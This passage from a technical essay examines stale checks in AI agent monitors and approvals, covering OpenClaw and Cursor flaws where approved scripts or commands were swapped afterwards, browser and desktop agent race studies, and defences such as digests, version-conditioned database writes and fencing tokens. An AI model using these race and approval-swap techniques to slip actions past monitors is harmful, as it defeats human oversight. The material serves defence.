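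Even if the arguments stay the same, a name in them can come to refer to something else. OpenClaw has had both of the problems that Bishop and Dilger distinguished, a changed object and a changed link between name and object. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval for `sh ./script.sh` and then rewrite the script before it ran. In GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026), a bare command name such as `tr` could run a different program if the search path changed after approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32043* (2026) concerns a working directory that the command reached through a symbolic link, and the race is nearly the same as the one Garfinkel described 23 years earlier.

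The script flaw also shows how easily a builder can miss some of the objects. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on March 7, 2026 that covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. The next day a maintainer found that scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, could still be changed the same way, and a complete fix followed on March 9. The same problem affects names for things other than files. If the shop's agent asks to refund "the customer's latest order" and the customer places another order during the check, the request will refer to a different purchase.

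The state of the world can change while the request and everything it names stay the same. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. Some facts expire, as when a one-time password stops working a few seconds after the agent reads it.

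Jiang and colleagues define the fault with two conditions. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page at the check, *s*<sub>u</sub> its state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action is vulnerable if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

The second condition excludes changes that don't matter to the action, such as new text elsewhere on the page. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for an agent that is about to promote a snapshot of data. An audit update and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The builder should therefore write down the exact fact that a verdict relies on. For the refund, "nobody has compensated this customer"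 is more useful than "the order has not changed", because correcting a typo in the address also changes the order.

An approval can become invalid even when the thing approved stays the same. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares to deploy some software and its only approval is then revoked. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a check on their version passes and the deployment goes ahead without permission. Policies can change too. GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026) reports that OpenClaw delivered queued actions without checking them against the current policy, so an action could run after an administrator had tightened the rules against it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining several security controls, adds that a different caller may present the permit.

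Checking each part of an approval separately can give the wrong answer. In Santos-Grueiro's hypothetical example, someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. If a monitor checks for a live approval, it finds approval 3, and if it then checks for an approval of the current version, it finds approval 4. Both checks pass, but no live approval covers version 8. The monitor has to check that the same approval is both live and for the current version.

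The monitor's own counters can also go wrong. Suppose the shop allows $1,000 of refunds a day and has paid out $500. Two requests for $400 arrive together. The monitor handles them in parallel, reads $500 for each, calculates a new total of $900 and approves both. The shop has refunded $1,300, but if the monitor saves the total it calculated for each request, the counter shows $900. Agents can easily cause this, because a model may request several tools in one reply and several agents may share a limit. *Agenra* can enforce quotas, but its formal results assume one call at a time. It also counts an approved attempt against the quota even if the tool then fails, so this kind of error leads to too many refusals rather than too many refunds. A counter is a copy of facts held elsewhere, like Janus's notes about sockets, so it can be wrong even without a race, for example if a colleague issues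 a refund from the payment company's dashboard.

For the $400 refund, the builder's list might look like this:

| What the verdict relies on | Who or what can change it before the refund commits |
|---|---|
| The request is for $400 | Software that rebuilds or retries the request |
| "Latest order" means the coffee machine | The customer, by placing another order |
| Nobody has compensated the customer | A colleague, a second agent or the overnight script |
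| A manager has approved the refund | The manager, or anyone who can edit the refund policy |
| The shop has refunded $500 today | Any other refund in progress |

An action can differ from what was approved even without a race. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 patched flaws from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code in which the product did something outside the scope of an approval or policy. Something had changed after the approval in only five. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, for example because the screen hid some of a command's arguments. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases by fixed rules that left out several kinds of flaw, so the proportions may not hold in general. They still suggest that a builder should compare what a person approved with what will run, even when nothing can change in between.

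### How likely a check is to be stale

For changes that happen at random, a short calculation gives the risk. Suppose a fact changes at an average rate *r*, and the check-to-action window lasts *w*. Divide the window into *n* tiny slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about *rw*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the slices become smaller, this approaches e<sup>−*rw*</sup>. The chance that the check is stale when the action commits is therefore

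P(stale) = 1 − e<sup>−*rw*</sup>.

The table gives the result for a window of 2 milliseconds, which might suit a check by fixed rules, 3 seconds for a language model, and 10 minutes for a person:

| Average rate of change | 2 milliseconds | 3 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | 0.003% | 4.9% | nearly 100% |
| Once an hour | 0.00006% | 0.08% | 15% |
| Once a day | 0.000002% | 0.003% | 0.7% |

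Even if the monitor responds instantly, the agent can lengthen the window between the check and the action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between dependent tool calls in one test environment. At a rate of one change a minute, the risk of a change during that gap is 2.8%.

When *rw* is small, the risk is almost equal to *rw*, so halving the window halves the risk. Halving a long window reduces the risk much less. If a fact changes once a minute on average, cutting a human approval from ten minutes to five still leaves a 99.3% chance that the check is stale.

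A verdict usually relies on several facts, and if they change independently, their rates of change add up. Five facts that each change once an hour make a ten-minute approval stale 57% of the time, compared with 15% for one fact. The formula also counts harmless changes, so if only one change in ten would alter the verdict, the builder can use a tenth of the rate. At one change a minute, the reduced rate gives a 0.5% risk of a stale verdict for the three-second check and 63% for the ten-minute approval.

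The builder also has to use the rate at which orders change while the agent is handling them. An order may change only twice in its lifetime, but those changes tend to come close together. A customer with a broken coffee machine may write to the agent and phone the shop within the same few minutes, which is when the agent is checking whether anyone has sent a replacement. An average over the order's whole life would make a change between the check and the action look much rarer than it is.

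The formula fails more seriously if someone chooses when the change happens. Watson's shortest windows lasted about 5,000 processor cycles, or 1.6 microseconds on the test machine. If the arguments had changed at random once a minute, a change would have fallen inside such a window about once in 38 million checks, but Watson's attacks succeeded every time. The longest window, in Sudo's monitor mode, was more than 80 times as long, but the extra length made no measurable difference to the effort an attack took.

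Suppose an attacker has a chance *a* of making a change inside the window, and ordinary changes continue independently. The check stays fresh only if neither happens, so

P(stale) = 1 − (1 − *a*)e<sup>−*rw*</sup>.

This is never less than 1 − e<sup>−*rw*</sup>, so the original formula gives a lower bound. If the attacker can reliably hit the window, *a* is close to 1 and the length of the window hardly matters. The attacker may not need much skill. Jiang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a web page the agent visits and sets it to change while the agent is thinking. The attacker doesn't have to break into the agent or its model, and the page still works normally for a human visitor. A dishonest customer of the shop could wait until the agent is processing a refund, then phone one of the agent's colleagues and ask for a replacement.

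Repeated attempts also help an attacker. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a failed try may look like ordinary use. The builder's list of who can change each fact should include anyone who can persuade someone else to change it. If an untrusted person is on the list, the builder should assume that the change will come at the worst moment. The random formula is suitable only for facts where no untrusted person can influence when the change happens.

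## Testing agents for stale checks

A list of the facts that can change shows where a check might go stale. To find out whether the agent would notice, a tester has to change a fact after the agent has read it and watch what the agent does.

The shop can lose $400 through either of two races. Suppose the agent reads the order at 9:59:50, the monitor reads it at 10:00:00, and the refund commits at 10:00:03. If the colleague books a replacement at 9:59:55, the agent proposes the refund based on a stale reading, but a monitor that looks up the order itself will find the replacement and block the refund. If the colleague books it at 10:00:01, as in the earlier example, the monitor's approval is already stale when the refund commits. A monitor that relies on the agent's transcript can't catch either race, because its information is as old as the agent's.

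Few measurements exist, and most of them concern stale readings. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, covers 39 papers, two of which are about such races. These are Lilienthal and Hong's study of tool calls, from August 2025, and Jiang and colleagues' study of browser agents, from March 2026. The survey's search was not exhaustive, and it missed a study of desktop agents from April 2026.

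### Tool calls that rely on an earlier reading

Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. AgentDojo pairs each user task with a correct sequence of tool calls. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two calls, since this race needs one call to read something and another to act on it. This left 66 of the 97 tasks. They then reviewed each task by hand and labelled it vulnerable if an earlier call read the state of a resource, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on that state being unchanged. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

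The definition covers most tasks in which an agent reads before it writes. The experiments counted sequences in which a change could do harm, but nobody changed the calendar during a run to see whether the agent would check it again.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, so the results describe a model that OpenAI released two and a half years ago, in May 2024. Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on the agent.

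Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent plans, for instance by adding an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66. According to the paper, the requests were already so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools even after they were reworded.

State monitoring tries to detect a vulnerable sequence as it unfolds. GPT-4o judged from tool descriptions whether each ordered pair of tools in an environment could form a risky check and use. During a run, a simple program followed the agent's calls and stopped any call that would complete a flagged pair. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences when the agent's calls came from AgentDojo's reference answers, but only 14% when the agent planned its own. Tool descriptions alone were not enough because a pair's risk also depends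 on the request and the rest of the plan.

The paper also gives the monitor's AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The monitor scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's own. For a detector that answers only yes or no,

AUC = (share of vulnerable sequences flagged + share of safe sequences left alone) / 2.

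With 14% flagged, a score of 0.57 means the monitor flagged essentially none of the safe sequences. This is less impressive because only 11 of the agent's plans were safe.

Tool fusing had the largest effect. It joins a risky pair of calls into one tool that makes both without returning to the model in between. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But fusing suits only pairs where the model doesn't have to evaluate the first result before the second call. A tool that fused an order lookup with a refund would itself have to check that nobody had already compensated the customer, or it would issue the refund regardless of what the lookup returned.

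With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper gives no raw counts, but it evaluated all 66 tasks, so the number fell from about eight runs to about five. It also doesn't explain how only 12% of runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, because the monitor detected 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans, which is about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, the improvement is only a drop in alarms from a monitor that misses most vulnerable plans. Either way, a difference of about three runs is too small to show that the combination works.

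### Pages that change while the agent is thinking

Jiang and colleagues did change the facts. They ran ten open-source agents on nine synthetic web pages, each programmed to change between the agent's observation and its action, and on five real websites. The table counts every agent on every case:

| What changes | Example | Synthetic cases | Real cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent chose | 3 | 2 | 35 of 50 |
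| Data | A ticket's price rises above the user's limit | 4 | 3 | 70 of 70 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | 2 | 0 | 20 of 20 |

Three agents (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted every layout change because they act on a named element of the page. Their clicks still reach an element that has moved, and usually fail if it is gone. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there when the click lands. One of them, Midscene, can read the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed too. Naming the element does not protect an agent when the button stays in place but the price beside it changes.

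These failure rates apply only when a relevant change arrives at a bad moment, and they don't measure how often that happens. Jiang and colleagues chose the real websites because they change often, as with Amazon's rotating promotions and Yahoo Finance's stock quotes. They did not measure how often ordinary pages change while an agent is planning. They put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. Some failures were also mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a price a few seconds old.

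Their defence checks the page just before the agent acts. When the agent observes the page, the software has the browser start recording any change to the page's elements, text, important attributes or layout. The recording continues while the model plans. The software then reads the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

The test of this defence used one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the defence, the agent failed all 14 cases, even when the system prompt warned it to be careful about page updates. With the defence, it failed none, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

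About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check of the record and the action, because browsers offer no way to do both at once. Jiang and colleagues ran two sets of 1,000 trials in which they timed page updates to hit this gap. Two updates hit it in one set and three in the other.

The study does not report the effect of false alarms. An agent that cancels whenever the page has changed will avoid wrong clicks, but it will also abandon many correct ones. A quote that refreshes every few seconds would stop almost every action by an agent that needs ten seconds to plan. The study reports that no wrong action went through, which would also be true of an agent that did nothing, and it does not report how many tasks the protected agent finished.

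Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 over ten desktop tasks. The time between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first, and checks for new windows. This check took less than 0.1 seconds and stopped the click in all 180 trials in which something visible had changed. However, it missed almost all changes in a web page that left the pixels the same. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

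Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, then tried Xu's check on 49 web tasks where pages change by themselves. The agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another, mostly because of live dashboards and brief notifications. Results varied by four to six points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the cause is plausible because comparing pixels doesn't distinguish a harmless refresh from one that ruins the click. Su and colleagues trained a small vision model to detect whether the agent's target is still there. With it, the first agent's success rate was 44.2%, higher than with no check, and the second's was 34.7%, the same as with no check.

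The same study comes closest to measuring how often things change when nobody interferes. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, about 17% of the agents' steps were stale, as measured by changes to the screen. Most of those changes were probably harmless. The vision model interrupted the agent's reasoning about once every two tasks, and cancelled a finished action only about three times in 100 tasks.

### Running the test on one's own agent

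None of these rates will transfer to the shop's agent, so the builder has to run a test. This is harder than it looks, because a failed run may be the test's fault. The change may have come too early, or the agent may never have received the old value. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, describe a framework that guards against such mistakes. Applied to the refund, their method looks like this:

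1. Let the agent read an order that shows no compensation, and confirm from the logs that this text reached the model. A record that the server sent the page isn't enough.
2. At the agent's next request, book a replacement. Make the change once, and leave the order page available so that an agent that looks again can succeed.
3. Judge the run by the payment processor's records, not by the agent's closing message.
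4. Repeat the task with no change, and with a change that doesn't matter, such as a corrected address. The agent should issue the refund both times. Otherwise an agent that never refunds anyone would get a perfect score.
5. Before testing a model, run two simple scripts through the task. One rereads the order before refunding and should pass, and the other trusts its first reading and should fail.

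The builder should also decide in advance which runs to throw out, such as those in which the replacement never registered. The grading needs testing too. Kadu and colleagues fed damaged run records to their pipeline. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but it caught only 25 of 39 in a set from an outside generator. Simple checks of the logs caught four of those 39.

The method was used on two office tasks. In the first, an agent booked a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 bookings when the confirmation page included neither a reminder to verify the location nor the current location. A reminder with a link to the source raised this to 2 of 16, and showing the current location raised it to 15 of 16.

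In the other task, an agent approved an insurance claim after the reimbursement limit had changed. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Correct approvals with no extra information | Correct approvals with the current policy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 therefore failed completely on one task and succeeded completely on the other. The instructions may partly explain this, since the insurance task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task had no equivalent. A builder can't assume that an agent which rechecks orders will also recheck addresses. The clinic result, from a much newer model, also matches the browser study's finding that a warning does little.

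Small samples can show that an agent fails, but they are poor evidence that it is safe. If an agent fails with probability *f* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Sixteen clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean runs.

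### Approvals that outlast what they approved

The evidence on stale approvals comes mainly from vulnerability records. The code editor Cursor asks the user before it starts a new tool server listed in a project's configuration file. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), someone with write access to a shared project could wait for a colleague to accept a harmless entry and then replace its command, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Check Point Research, which reported the flaw, explains that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name and ignored its contents. One approval covered every later run, so the attacker could replace the command at any time after it was given. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports that since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for a new approval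 whenever an entry changes.

OpenClaw's records show how hard it is to tie an approval to everything it depends on. In one of the flaws described earlier, an attacker could redirect the directory in which an approved command was to run. GCVE's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) explains that the approval step compared the directory's name as text, and the machine that ran the command worked out later where the name led. Version 2026.2.25 fixed this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27545 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar flaw that lasted until version 2026.2.26 and let an attacker redirect a parent directory instead.

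The same thing happened with scripts that changed after approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-32921 Detail* lists version 2026.3.8 as the fix, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* reports that approvals didn't cover files run by two other programs, tsx and jiti, until version 2026.3.11.

These records show that stale approvals occur in widely used products, but not how often they have caused harm. The Cursor record, for example, noted no known exploitation in August 2025. Stale approvals are also hard to count because they aren't always labeled as races. The Cursor record classifies its flaw as command injection. Research papers are hard to count for the same reason. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* argues that checking a tool's description once and trusting it on every later call is essentially the same fault as acting on a stale file, yet the papers on these two subjects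 don't cite one another. Its count of two papers therefore leaves out some related work under other names.

Some findings from the agent studies also apply to monitors. Jiang and colleagues' method of recording changes and checking the record just before acting would work for an approval too, if the recording starts when the monitor reads its facts. Monitors also share the problem of harmless changes. The failure rates do not apply to monitors, because an agent may happen to reread the order, but nothing rereads it after the monitor's verdict unless the builder has added a step to do so.

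This makes the monitor easier to test than the agent. In a test account, the builder can add a pause between the monitor's verdict and the refund, book the replacement during the pause, then let the request continue. If the refund goes through, no later step checks for existing compensation. A single run usually reveals this. The builder can repeat the test for each fact on the list, including the manager's approval and the daily total. For approvals that last longer than one action, the builder can edit the approved script, tool configuration or directory a day later and see whether the software asks for approval again.

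## Joining the check to the action

A check can be atomic with the action it approves if either the component that decides also controls the commit point, or the service that commits the action can make the commit conditional on the state that the monitor checked. Any competing change then happens either before the combined check and commit, which will detect it, or after the action has committed. Without either arrangement, a competing change can happen between the check and the commit, however short the gap.

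*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a version of this rule. The proof considers a "split" system, which decides in one step and acts in another, and needs only three events. The system approves an action that the current state permits, an outside change to the state makes the action no longer permitted, and the system then acts on the recorded approval. A better policy can't prevent this, because the policy's decision was correct for the state it received. The proof assumes that outside changes can come at any moment and that the system can't delay them. Fernandez therefore treats locks and transactions as ways of joining the decision and the action into a single step, not as exceptions to the result.

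Most policy engines count as split under this test, because a program sends an engine such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar the facts of a request, receives an answer and then acts on it. Connecting the engine to a live database narrows the gap but doesn't remove it, because the engine still reads the database before the program acts. Fernandez compared eight mechanisms and rated only one, Fernandez's own protocol, as fully atomic, but the ratings describe typical deployments. A builder can join the check to the action with any engine by taking a lock before calling the engine and releasing it after the action.

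*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for cloud infrastructure in which the same component decides and acts. The agent only proposes changes, and a control plane compares each proposal with the true state of the system and carries out the ones it approves. This added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. The guarantees depend on every change to the state going through the same executor. A shop would struggle to ensure this, since its staff and customers also change orders and another company runs the payment processor. It will mostly have to attach conditions to its writes.

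### Tying the approval to one exact action

The builder first has to make sure that the action the monitor approves is the one that runs. If the monitor and executor are on the same machine, the software can do this by copying the tool call once into memory that neither the agent nor its tools can change. The monitor checks that copy and the executor runs it, without going back to the original or rebuilding the request from a template. This removes the double read that Watson exploited in system-call wrappers, but what a name in the copy refers to can still change after the check.

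The next step is to replace names with references that always point to the same object. The shop's software can turn "the customer's latest order" into an order number before the monitor sees the request, and a deployment tool can replace the name of a code branch with the identifier of one commit. A program that needs a file can open it first, then check and use the open descriptor, which nobody can redirect to another file.

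Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues describe a problem with this approach in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. Suppose a private directory contains a file whose permissions let everyone read it. Other users can't reach the file because they can't enter the directory. A privileged program that opens the file and checks only the file's permissions will wrongly conclude that they may read it. The file's contents can also change while the program holds the descriptor.

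A private copy is harder to keep when approval and execution happen on different machines or hours apart. The monitor can then approve a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content of the request. Changing even one character produces a different digest, and with a good digest function nobody can feasibly construct another request that matches. For the refund, this works as follows:

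1. The software writes out the complete request, including the order number, amount, currency and destination, and leaves nothing to fill in later.
2. The monitor approves it and issues a permission that contains the digest, an expiry time and a serial number.
3. Just before committing, the refund service computes the digest of the request it is about to send. If the two digests differ, it refuses.
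4. The service changes the permission's status from "issued" to "used" in one atomic step. Any later attempt finds it used and fails.

The software needs a fixed format because the same request with its fields in a different order would have a different digest. The digest also has to cover everything that determines the action's effect. If the action runs a script, the digest must cover the script's contents, which OpenClaw's approvals at first left out.

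The serial number alone doesn't make the permission single-use. Two servers could receive copies of the permission at the same moment, each find that it hasn't seen the number before, and both send the refund. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires one authoritative record of whether the permission has been used.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the language-model reviewer in its coding agent Codex, describes a similarly narrow approval. When the reviewer denies an action, the user can override the denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can deny it again. Cursor's old approvals were much broader, covering whatever command someone later put under an approved name. OpenAI cautions that the review is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

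Even a perfect digest only fixes the request. The digest of the $400 refund will still match after the colleague has booked a replacement.

### Refusing the refund at version 18

To catch the replacement, the shop can give each order a version number that the database raises with every change. The monitor then approves the refund for one version only, and the race from the earlier example goes like this:

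- **10:00:00.** The monitor reads the order at version 17, finds no compensation and approves the refund for version 17.
- **10:00:01.** The colleague books a replacement, which raises the order to version 18.
- **10:00:03.** The refund service tries to mark the order "refund pending", on condition that it is still at version 17. The database finds version 18 and changes nothing, so the service never contacts the payment processor.

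In a typical database, the conditional write is a single command:

```
UPDATE orders
SET compensation = 'refund pending', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 5012 AND version = 17;
```

The database tests the condition and makes the change as one operation, so no booking can come between them. It then returns the number of rows it changed. The service can send the refund if that number is one and must stop if it is zero. After a refusal, the monitor can check the order again, and this time it will find the replacement.

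The payment processor has no access to the shop's orders, so it can't check whether the order is at version 17. The condition works because the shop has moved the decision into its own database. Once the order is marked "refund pending", the customer is getting money, and the booking software has to refuse a replacement. If the colleague had tried to book one at 10:00:04, the booking would have failed as the refund did. This protects the shop only if every form of compensation goes through the same conditional write. A voucher tool that ignores the mark, for example, could still compensate a customer twice.

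The refund can still fail after the service has marked the order. If the processor declines it, the service can remove the mark. If the processor doesn't respond, the mark should stay until someone finds out whether the refund went through, since sending the request again could pay the customer twice.

A builder can easily defeat this protection by accident. The version in the condition must come from the same read as the facts that the monitor judged. If the refund service looks up the current version just before it writes, it will get 18, make the write conditional on version 18, and succeed. The approval therefore has to include the version number, ideally inside the digest.

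The same applies when a person approves an action. Fernandez shows that passing a decision to a reviewer moves the problem to the moment when the reviewer's answer takes effect. If a manager sees the order at version 17 in the evening and approves the refund the next morning, the approval should apply only to version 17. If the order has changed overnight, the service can refuse the refund and show the manager what changed.

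Version numbers also cause needless refusals, because even correcting a typo in the address raises the version. The shop could instead make the write conditional on the relevant fact, by replacing `version = 17` with `compensation = 'none'`. The refund would then go through after an address correction but not after a colleague books a replacement. But the builder would have to list every fact behind the verdict, and the write wouldn't check any that were left out. A condition on a value also can't detect that the value changed and then changed back. This is harmless if a colleague books a replacement and then cancels it, but riskier if someone revokes a manager's approval and then gives it again for a different purpose.

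Needless refusals matter most when approval is slow. If a record changes at an average rate *r* and the approval takes time *w*, the chance that the version is still current is e<sup>−*rw*</sup>, so the average number of attempts is e<sup>*rw*</sup>. For a record that changes once a minute, a three-second check needs 1.05 attempts on average. A ten-minute human approval would need about 22,000, so in practice it would never succeed. For a record that changes often, the builder needs a narrower condition or a way to stop the changes.

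Many web services also offer conditional writes. The caller sets the `If-Match` header to the version it last read, and a service that supports the header refuses the write if the version has changed. A service that doesn't support the header may ignore it and carry out the write. The builder should therefore test that the service refuses a write sent with an outdated version.

### Stopping changes with a lock

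A lock prevents the competing change instead of detecting it afterwards. The shop's software locks the order before the monitor reads it and unlocks it after the refund commits. Anyone else who wants to change the order has to wait. This is tolerable for a three-second check, but few shops would accept it for a ten-minute approval, during which the colleague on the phone couldn't change the order.

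If the program that holds the lock crashes, the order could stay locked indefinitely. Designers therefore often use a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. But a lease can expire while its holder is still working. Suppose the refund service takes a 30-second lease and then stalls for 40 seconds. The colleague gets the next lease and books a replacement. When the refund service resumes, it marks the order for a refund without detecting that its lease has expired.

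A fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease, prevents this. The database rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has received for that order. If the refund service holds token 8 and the colleague's software has already written with token 9, the refund service's write fails.

The colleague's software should present its token when it reads the order as well as when it writes. Otherwise the late write with token 8 could arrive after the colleague has read the order but before the booking. The database would accept that write because it had not yet received token 9, and would then accept the booking, which relied on an outdated reading of the order.

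A fencing token works only if the service that commits the change checks it. The payment processor won't check it, so the token again has to protect the write that sets the mark in the shop's own database.

### Reserving money before spending it

Spending limits need a slightly different technique. Suppose the shop allows $500 of refunds a day and has paid out nothing yet today. Two $300 requests arrive at the same time. The monitor compares each with the full $500 and approves both, and the shop pays out $600.

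A version number on the daily total would prevent this but would also cause many unnecessary conflicts. If ten requests for $20 arrived together, the first to commit would change the version and invalidate the other nine, although all ten fit within the limit.

The shop can instead reserve the money before it sends the refund. In one atomic step, the database tests whether the money already spent, the money already reserved and the new amount come to no more than $500. If so, it adds the new amount to the reserved total. The two requests then go like this:

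| Step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Request A reserves $300 | $0 | $300 | $200 |
| Request B asks for $300, and the database refuses | $0 | $300 | $200 |
| The processor accepts refund A | $300 | $0 | $200 |

Arrival order determines which request succeeds, but the total can't exceed $500. The monitor no longer has to check spending against the limit, so it can't rely on an outdated total. The ten $20 requests would all pass.

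If refund A fails, the service releases its $300 and request B can try again. If the service gets no answer from the processor, it should keep the reservation until it knows the outcome. If the reservation expires automatically after a minute, the delayed refund may still go through after another request has taken the money. Refunds that colleagues issue from the payment company's dashboard don't change the reserved total, so the shop has to block them or leave some room for them.

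The refund now depends on several conditions holding at once. The order must be at the right version, the permission must be unused, and the money must be available. A database transaction can check them together as it marks the order, marks the permission as used and reserves the $400. If any condition fails, the database undoes all three changes. The transaction should also check that the manager's approval is still in effect and covers this version of the order.

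A transaction doesn't always isolate its commands fully. Many databases default to a weaker setting, where one transaction can read the manager's approval while another revokes it, and both can commit. The strictest setting, usually called "serializable", makes the result the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. Fernandez adds that a transaction around the write alone isn't enough, because if the program calls the policy engine before starting the transaction, there is still a gap between the check and the write.

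### Checking again just before acting

Rereading the order just before sending the refund reduces accidents, and it needs no version numbers or cooperation from other software. For an order that changes once a minute, cutting the gap from three seconds to 50 milliseconds lowers the risk of a stale check from 4.9% to 0.08%. But Fernandez describes the gap as "merely shifted, not closed," because the second check and the refund are still separate steps and the order can change between them.

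Joining the check to the action matters when an attacker is trying to exploit the gap between them, as Dean and Hu's work on Unix's `access()` call shows. They proved that the Unix interface offered no deterministic fix, and their proof extends to any resource that a program can't check and acquire in a single atomic operation. They proposed repeating the checks instead, and hoped that *k* extra rounds would protect programs in practice because an attacker would have to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row.

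Their experiments seemed to support the idea. On a machine with two processors, the attack on a single check succeeded 117,573 times in a million. With one extra round, they saw no successes in hundreds of thousands of attempts. They then made the races easy to win by adding pauses of randomly varying length to the program. The attack beat a single check almost every time, but with five extra rounds it succeeded in about 0.55% of attempts.

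The attack by Borisov and colleagues a year later relied on long chains of directories, which could force Linux to read more than 300 megabytes to look up one file name. Adding rounds didn't rescue the defence:

| Extra rounds | Races to win | Linux | Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| 100 | 201 | 22 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 83 of 100 | not tested | not tested |

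The Linux attack did better against 1,000 rounds than against 100 because it used longer chains of directories. Winning 2,001 races in a row 83% of the time implies about a 99.99% chance of winning each one. Dean and Hu's formula, *p*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>, was correct, but extra rounds help only if *p*, the chance of winning a single race, is well below 1, and the attacker could control *p*. Random delays didn't help either, because the attacker could observe when each call began. Borisov and colleagues also tested a version that made its calls in random order. The attacker could tell which call was in progress from information the operating system exposes, and won between 19 and 88 of 100 trials with 100 extra rounds.

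Tsafrir and colleagues report that Hu conceded the attack had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. They designed a stronger probabilistic defence, but later work defeated defences of that kind too.

Shrinking a window therefore makes a harmful change less likely only when the timing of the change is independent of the window. An attacker can time the change to fall within the window or make the window longer. In the shop, a dishonest customer might send many requests so that an approved refund waits in a queue after its final check. A conditional write closes the window, because it fails if a change arrives during the delay.

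Rechecking just before the action is still worthwhile when nothing better is available. Browser agents have to rely on this because their defences can't combine the final check of a page and the click into a single step. Builders should expect a late recheck to reduce accidents, but shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker.

### How operating systems closed the gap

Borisov and colleagues recommended a way to avoid `access()`. The privileged program starts a second process, which permanently gives up the extra privileges and tries to open the file. The operating system checks the user's permission as part of opening it. If the file opens, the second process passes the open descriptor back to the first. The attacker can still swap links, but the operating system will open only a file that the user may read.

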